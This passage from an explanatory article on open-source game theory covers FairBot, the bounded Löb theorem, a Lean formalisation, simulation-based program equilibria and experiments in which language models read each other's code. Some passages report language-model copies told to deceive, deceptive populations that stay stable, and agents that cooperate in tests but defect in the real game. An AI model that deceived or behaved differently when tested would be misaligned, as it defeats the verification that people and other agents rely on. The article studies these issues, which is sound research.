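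For FairBot and PrudentBot, the question leads to an unsolved problem in logic. Any statement can be proved from a contradiction in a few more lines. So a proof that a search for a proof of up to k symbols failed also shows that the system has no proof of a contradiction of up to nearly k symbols. The logicians Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák found a lower bound on the length of such a consistency proof, but according to Duclaux and colleagues, it is still unknown whether about k symbols are enough.

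They answer the question about PrudentBot by writing a bounded version that uses the same k for both searches and working out how it plays. It does defect against CooperateBot. Against FairBot, CIMCIC and its own copy, it cooperates if the proof that a search failed fits within k. Otherwise, both programs defect in those matches, and PrudentBot defects against all 14 programs they tested it on, just as DefectBot would. So a bounded PrudentBot exists, but it is unknown whether it ever cooperates with any program in the library.

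### What the computer has checked

Duclaux and colleagues formalised these results in about 159,000 lines of Lean, including some 11,000 theorems and lemmas. They designed the definitions and the statements to prove, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code in about two months. Lean checks every step, so a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. A badly chosen definition could still make a theorem mean something unintended, so the researchers list the ten definitions that a sceptical reader has to inspect.

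The largest part, 96,000 lines, deals with how much work it takes to check a proof inside the system. Critch and colleagues had assumed that this work is proportional to the proof's length, but the Lean version proves only that it grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16. That bound is enough for the bounded Löb theorem, which uses it only for proofs that are very short compared with k, but the "large k" the theorem requires may then be very large. For k = 10¹², log₂ k is about 40, and 40¹⁶ is about 4 × 10²⁵, far more than k. Ignoring constant factors, k overtakes (log₂ k)¹⁶ only above roughly 3 × 10³². These are upper bounds, so two FairBots may well cooperate at k = 10¹², but the formalisation does not prove that they do.

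It proves what the programs would return instead of running them, because their searches would take far too long. It settles 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs, including each program against itself. The other nine all involve FairBot or CIMCIC, and their outcomes depend on the length of a proof that a search has failed. For example, one program cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent matches CUPOD(k) symbol for symbol. Its search fails against FairBot, so it cooperates. FairBot cooperates only if it can prove, within k symbols, that the other program's search of length k fails.

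Critch and colleagues posed ten open problems in 2022, and Duclaux and colleagues work on four of them. For the other six, "open" in the table below means that Duclaux and colleagues report no solution.

| | Problem from 2022 | State in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prove Löb's theorem without the sentence Ψ | Open |
| 2 | Find when a population containing FairBots evolves to reward verifiable cooperation | Open, apart from simulations with small sets of programs |
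| 3 | FairBot against CUPOD | (D, C), in the symmetric proof system |
| 4 | Get two FairBots to run and cooperate on an ordinary computer, using a smarter proof search | Open |
| 5 | CUPOD against CIMCIC | (C, C), (C, D) or (D, D), depending on the length of proofs about failed searches |
| 6 | FairBot against DIMCID | (D, D) for large k, because DIMCID always defects |
| 7 | Extend the bounded Löb theorem to a full logic that keeps track of proof lengths | Open |
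| 8 | Use that logic to compute the k that each program needs in a given match | Open |
| 9 | Construct a bounded PrudentBot | Constructed, but its cooperation with FairBot and with itself is undecided |
| 10 | Construct a program for a game with a third action, "encroach" | Open |

In the tenth problem, encroaching is more tempting than defecting and does the other player more harm. The program should first search for a proof of mutual cooperation, then, if it finds none, for a proof of mutual defection, and encroach only if both searches fail. The second search has to take into account that the first one failed, and the same difficulty leaves PrudentBot's behaviour undecided.

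## How much does this tell us about real AI systems?

Critch's essay calls for more research before people build many agents that read and write code. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe how two such agents might meet. Two charitable funds each have $10,000 left to give away, and an AI system decides how each fund spends it. Both funds value a dollar spent fighting global warming at 2 units, but each values a dollar spent cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both clean streets, each fund gets 30,000 units. If both fight global warming, each gets 40,000, because it also values the other's donation. If one cleans streets while the other fights global warming, the first gets 50,000 and the second gets 20,000.

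This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the systems might well be able to read each other's code, since donors may demand to see how a fund makes its decisions. But FairBot's result would help only if the systems reasoned in a way the theorem covers, finished in reasonable time, and disclosed the code that actually determines what they do. Someone would also have to choose to build them that way.

### Reasoners that don't write formal proofs

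Critch and colleagues expect their results to extend beyond programs that search for formal proofs to agents that meet three requirements. The agent's language must be able to express numbers, computable functions and abbreviations. The agent must have some process for deriving beliefs from other beliefs, as a proof derives a theorem from axioms. Its language must also be able to describe these derivations and how much time or space they take, so that it can express, for example, the belief that p can be derived quickly or in little space. A reasoner that lacks one of these abilities would become more powerful by gaining it, so they regard all three as features of general intelligence. They see this as some reason to expect very general AI systems to behave as the theorems predict.

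The argument makes it plausible that a capable system could reason like FairBot, but acting on the conclusion might not be safe. FairBot is unexploitable only because everything it proves is true, whereas a language model can write a convincing argument for something false. If the model cooperated whenever it had written a convincing argument that its opponent would cooperate, an opponent could exploit it. In Filan's February 2026 podcast interview, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld treats the proofs as something of a metaphor for well-founded beliefs, and accepts that real systems would work somewhat differently from the mathematical model.

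Critch and colleagues also answer the worry that logic is too rigid for agents that act partly at random. They describe a probabilistic FairBot that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. When two such programs play each other, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, for large k and q of at least 0.5.

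If q = 0.95, each program defects at most 5% of the time. The chance that at least one defects is then at most 10%, so both cooperate at least 90% of the time. If their random choices are independent, that minimum rises to 0.95², or 90.25%. With the payoffs from the 2016 paper, this small amount of randomness lowers each program's average payoff only slightly, from 2 points to 1.95.

Only the actions are random here, though. Each program still has a complete proof about its opponent's probabilities, based on the opponent's exact code. The authors suggest that agents with only probabilistic knowledge of each other might also cooperate this way, but the theorem doesn't cover an agent that is 95% sure of its opponent's code.

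### Institutions that inspect each other

The same authors apply the idea to human institutions, which already have some transparency. A company can read another company's bylaws, and a government can read another country's constitution. If two institutions have both adopted FairBot's rule, their representatives can inspect the other side's policies, culture and personnel and attach the findings to a "cooperative affidavit", which makes roughly this argument:

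1. This document and the attached records are a self-fulfilling prediction that both institutions will cooperate.
2. Members of both can read it and can therefore tell that the other institution will cooperate.
3. Each institution's policies are such that it cooperates once it concludes this.
4. So both will cooperate.

The affidavit is a statement of fact and carries no penalty for breaking it. It works only if the third point is true, so most of the effort goes into adopting the right policies beforehand and letting the other side verify them. The reasoning is circular, but the bounded Löb theorem shows that some circular arguments of this kind are valid.

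Economists have long studied self-fulfilling predictions, for example in currency crises, where investors who expect a currency to fall sell it and so make it fall. Critch and colleagues cite this literature, including Paul Krugman's warning that it is very hard to tell such crises from ones that were coming anyway. The affidavit has a similar problem. Unlike a program's source code, an institution's written policies and culture don't completely determine what it does. Its leaders can change their minds after the inspection, and an unenforced document gives them no reason not to.

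### Finding a proof, or running the opponent

FairBot's exhaustive search takes exponential time. Even for a proof of only 100 characters, with an alphabet of only 50, there would be about 10¹⁷⁰ strings to try. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If the designers put the proof of mutual cooperation first in the search, both programs find it in a fraction of a second.

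This reply is correct, but it leaves some of the work to the designers. The right proof depends on the details of both programs, so a proof prepared for one opponent may fail for another. The authors acknowledge a trade-off between speed and how much the programs may differ, and suggest using the heuristics of existing proof software. AI has since made guided proof search much more practical, but even Duclaux and colleagues, whose AI agents wrote most of their Lean proofs, did not run FairBot itself.

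The main alternative is to simulate the opponent. The obvious program runs its opponent and copies the result, but two such programs would keep running each other forever. In 2019 Oesterheld proposed a simple remedy:

```
Given the opponent's source code:
    with probability ε: return C
    otherwise: run the opponent against this program
               and return whatever it returns
```

Conitzer and Oesterheld use ε = 1%. When two copies meet, the first runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on. Each call has a 1% chance of ending the chain by returning C without running the other program, so the chain is 100 calls long on average and exceeds 500 calls less than 1% of the time. The call before the last one copies its C, and so on back to the start, so the two programs always cooperate. A designer who submitted DefectBot instead would get 3 points 1% of the time and 1 point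 otherwise, an average of 1.02 instead of the 2 from cooperating.

Simulation works on any code that runs, even code too tangled to prove anything about, and it needs no formal logic. But unlike FairBot, Oesterheld's program is slightly exploitable, because it cooperates with DefectBot 1% of the time. A smaller ε reduces this risk but lengthens the chain, which takes about 1/ε calls. Filan finds this wasteful, since a proof of cooperation can make those calls unnecessary. Oesterheld replies that a clever compiler, the software that turns source code into something a machine can run, could recognise the pattern and skip most of the calls.

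Long chains matter because real systems have time limits. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes a program that simulates its opponent for at most one second and copies the result. It would cooperate with Oesterheld's program if the simulation finished, but it defects if the chain takes too long. Any agent with limited resources can fail this way, whether it uses simulation or proof.

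With three players the problem gets worse. If each program simulates both of the others 99% of the time, each call leads to an average of 1.98 further calls, which means over 900 calls ten levels down. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* calls this a "hydra of simulations". It proposes giving all the simulations the same sequence of random numbers, so that they stop at the same point. The theory is much simpler if the players share a public source of random numbers, but then they also have to agree on which source to use. If each player uses its own source, one player's simulation may show a third player defecting while another's shows everyone cooperating, and the two cannot coordinate a punishment.

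At least in the two-player game, one designer can use proof and the other simulation. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that Oesterheld's simulation-based program and a proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other and form a program equilibrium. The reason is easiest to see with CIMCIC, which looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, so will you". Oesterheld's program either cooperates outright or copies CIMCIC's move, so the statement is easy to prove. CIMCIC therefore cooperates, and so does Oesterheld's program.

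### Publishing a neural network

Anyone can read in FairBot's code that it returns C if it finds a proof. A neural network's behaviour instead comes from millions or billions of numbers, called weights, and a developer could publish all of them without enabling anyone to prove much about what the network will do. You can always prove what a network returns for a particular input by writing out the whole calculation, but two agents that both try to retrace each other's calculations in full face the infinite regress again.

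Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, see this opacity as the main reason program equilibrium has remained largely theoretical. They propose that agents write their strategies as source code and use language models to interpret each other's code. In their method, a language model repeatedly rewrites its program in response to the opponent's, guided by the resulting payoffs and by tests of whether the code runs. The method solved several coordination games and a task in which agents gather food together. These tasks are easier than a Prisoner's Dilemma because the players mostly want the same outcome.

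The proposal works for a system that hands its decisions over to the published program. If the network can replace the program at the last moment, or if the program asks the network what to do, reading the program isn't enough. Duclaux and colleagues hope that research into how networks work internally will eventually let agents reason about each other directly, but they describe a large gap between their small programs and language models.

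### What language models do with source code

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can predict what a program will do. They took 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked the models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They ran the programs to find the correct answers. They also tested versions with neutral class names and versions with every name scrambled, to check that the models weren't relying on revealing names such as "TitForTat".

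| Model | Original names | Neutral class names | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| Kimi K2, told to reason step by step | 86.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4.1, told to reason step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, told to reason step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering directly | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

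The best models clearly followed the logic of the code, although they did worse on programs that act at random. Much stronger models now exist, so these scores are best treated as a minimum. But the task resembles Critch's warm-up question about CooperateBot more than his main one, because the opponent never reads any code, so no program has to predict another program that is predicting it.

In a second experiment, two copies of Kimi K2 each wrote a program to play a game against the other's. The programs played ten rounds, and then each copy saw the other's code and rewrote its own. This happened ten times in each of ten runs. Some copies were told only to maximise their score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. The games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can take coins that belong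 to the other player.

The cooperative programs lost a few points to the other two types. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to simulate evolution, with more successful types becoming more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In the Coin Game, the pure score-maximisers took over.

We can learn little from these results about cooperation through source code, because the programs analysed their opponent's code most in the first of the ten stages and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler, and many ended up as variants of tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. Unlike FairBot, that strategy needs more than one round.

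### Evolution and partial transparency

Duclaux and colleagues study the single game, where each player gets 2 points for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. For eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot, CUPOD and a version of tit for tat, they computed every equilibrium between designers who may choose one program or randomise among several. The equilibria fall into three groups: those where everyone cooperates, those where everyone defects, and a single mixture in which both players cooperate 11/18 of the time and average 1.5 points. FairBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, where each designer chooses it with probability at least 1/9.

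In simulations of evolution from random starting mixtures of the eight programs, every population reached full cooperation, even though mutual defection remained an equilibrium. FairBot has an advantage even in a population made up mostly of DefectBots. Both types get 0 against DefectBot, but FairBots get 2 against each other, so they do better on average, however few they are. FairBot often ended up sharing the population with CooperateBot and tit for tat, since all three cooperate with one another.

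The result holds up fairly well when the assumptions change. With ten programs instead of eight, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. Two of FairBot's matches depend on how long a proof of a failed search must be, which is an unsolved question. Under the opposite assumption about that length, the figure for the original eight programs was 95.9%. But the researchers chose the programs, and the random mixtures included FairBot from the start, so the result doesn't show that a program like FairBot would appear if nobody wrote it.

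They then gave the programs less information. Instead of the opponent's code, each program receives probabilities for which program it is facing. It adds up the probabilities of the programs it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total is high enough. Suppose FairBot is told that its opponent is FairBot with probability 60%, CooperateBot with 30% and DefectBot with 10%. It would cooperate with the first two, so the total is 90%, and a FairBot that requires 80% cooperates. If the opponent is actually DefectBot, FairBot is exploited, so it no longer has a guarantee against exploitation.

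More transparency generally led to more cooperation, and the change was abrupt. Transparency ranged from 0 (no information about the opponent) to 1 (its exact identity). When programs required 80% certainty and the information concerned how the opponent behaves, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. The threshold was 0.14 when programs required only 50% certainty, and when they required complete certainty, only full transparency was enough. The exceptions were a few cases at low transparency, where populations cycled through partial cooperation without settling.

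A theorem in the same paper identifies when transparency makes no difference. A player has "undetectable deviations" if, whatever program she submits and whatever information it receives, she could swap it for one that looks the same to her opponent but takes any action she likes. If both players have undetectable deviations, the equilibria in which neither randomises have exactly the same outcomes as those of the ordinary game.

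To prove this, suppose two programs cooperate in equilibrium. One designer replaces hers with a program that looks the same but defects. The opponent's program still cooperates because it receives the same information as before, so she gets the higher payoff for defecting against a cooperator. The original pair was therefore not an equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves mutual defection as the only equilibrium.

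So how much information agents disclose matters less than whether it constrains what they do. For example, if one agent can only observe how another behaves on certain test inputs, the other can behave differently on every other input. The tests are useful only if the tested agent can't tell them from the real game. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* runs into this problem with a program that tests whether its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot. The opponent can read the code of the program it faces, so it can cooperate in the test and defect in the real match.

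### Would capable agents cooperate?

The forum post *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* accepts that advanced AI systems may be able to solve Prisoner's Dilemmas with commitments like FairBot's, but disputes that they would therefore cooperate in general. Players in a Prisoner's Dilemma need only a way to reach mutual cooperation, whereas players who are bargaining disagree about which agreement to reach. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Each gains by committing first to driving straight, before learning what the other will do, but if both make that commitment, they crash, which is the worst outcome for both.

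A common reply is that capable agents would commit to a fair demand and refuse unfair ones. According to the post, this solves the problem only if almost everyone does it, and even very capable agents may not settle on the same way of bargaining, because they may have to commit before thinking the problem through and because the best way to bargain depends on whom they expect to meet. The post still predicts that smart agents will mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, partly because more agents will accept fair demands than unfair ones. The disagreement is over whether the theory guarantees this, and the results proved about FairBot do not guarantee it.

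Programs can sustain an unfair bargain even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose one player cooperates all the time and the other only 60% of the time, and each player's program defects unless the other program is exactly the one the players agreed on. With the 2016 payoffs, the first player gets 1.2 points on average and the second 2.4. Both get more than the 1 point from mutual defection, so neither has a reason to switch. Oesterheld tells Filan that he has very mixed feelings about results showing that programs can sustain so many outcomes, which game theorists often welcome, because many of the outcomes are bad. He suggests that giving programs less information, such as only how similar they are to each other, might leave fewer bad equilibria. This complicates the finding that more transparency brings more cooperation.

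Designers also have to choose the right programs. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that program equilibrium assumes rational designers and doesn't address how an AI system should reason or learn. They write that a learning system would ideally discover on its own that it could use a program like Oesterheld's.

People have held a few tournaments for programs that can read each other's code, and most of the entries were much cruder than FairBot. Filan took part in one with short programs and a time limit, where many entrants just searched the opponent's code for text that signalled cooperation. Oesterheld recalls an earlier tournament in which programs looked for particular words in each other's code. As he remembers it, the winning program contained the right words but defected anyway.
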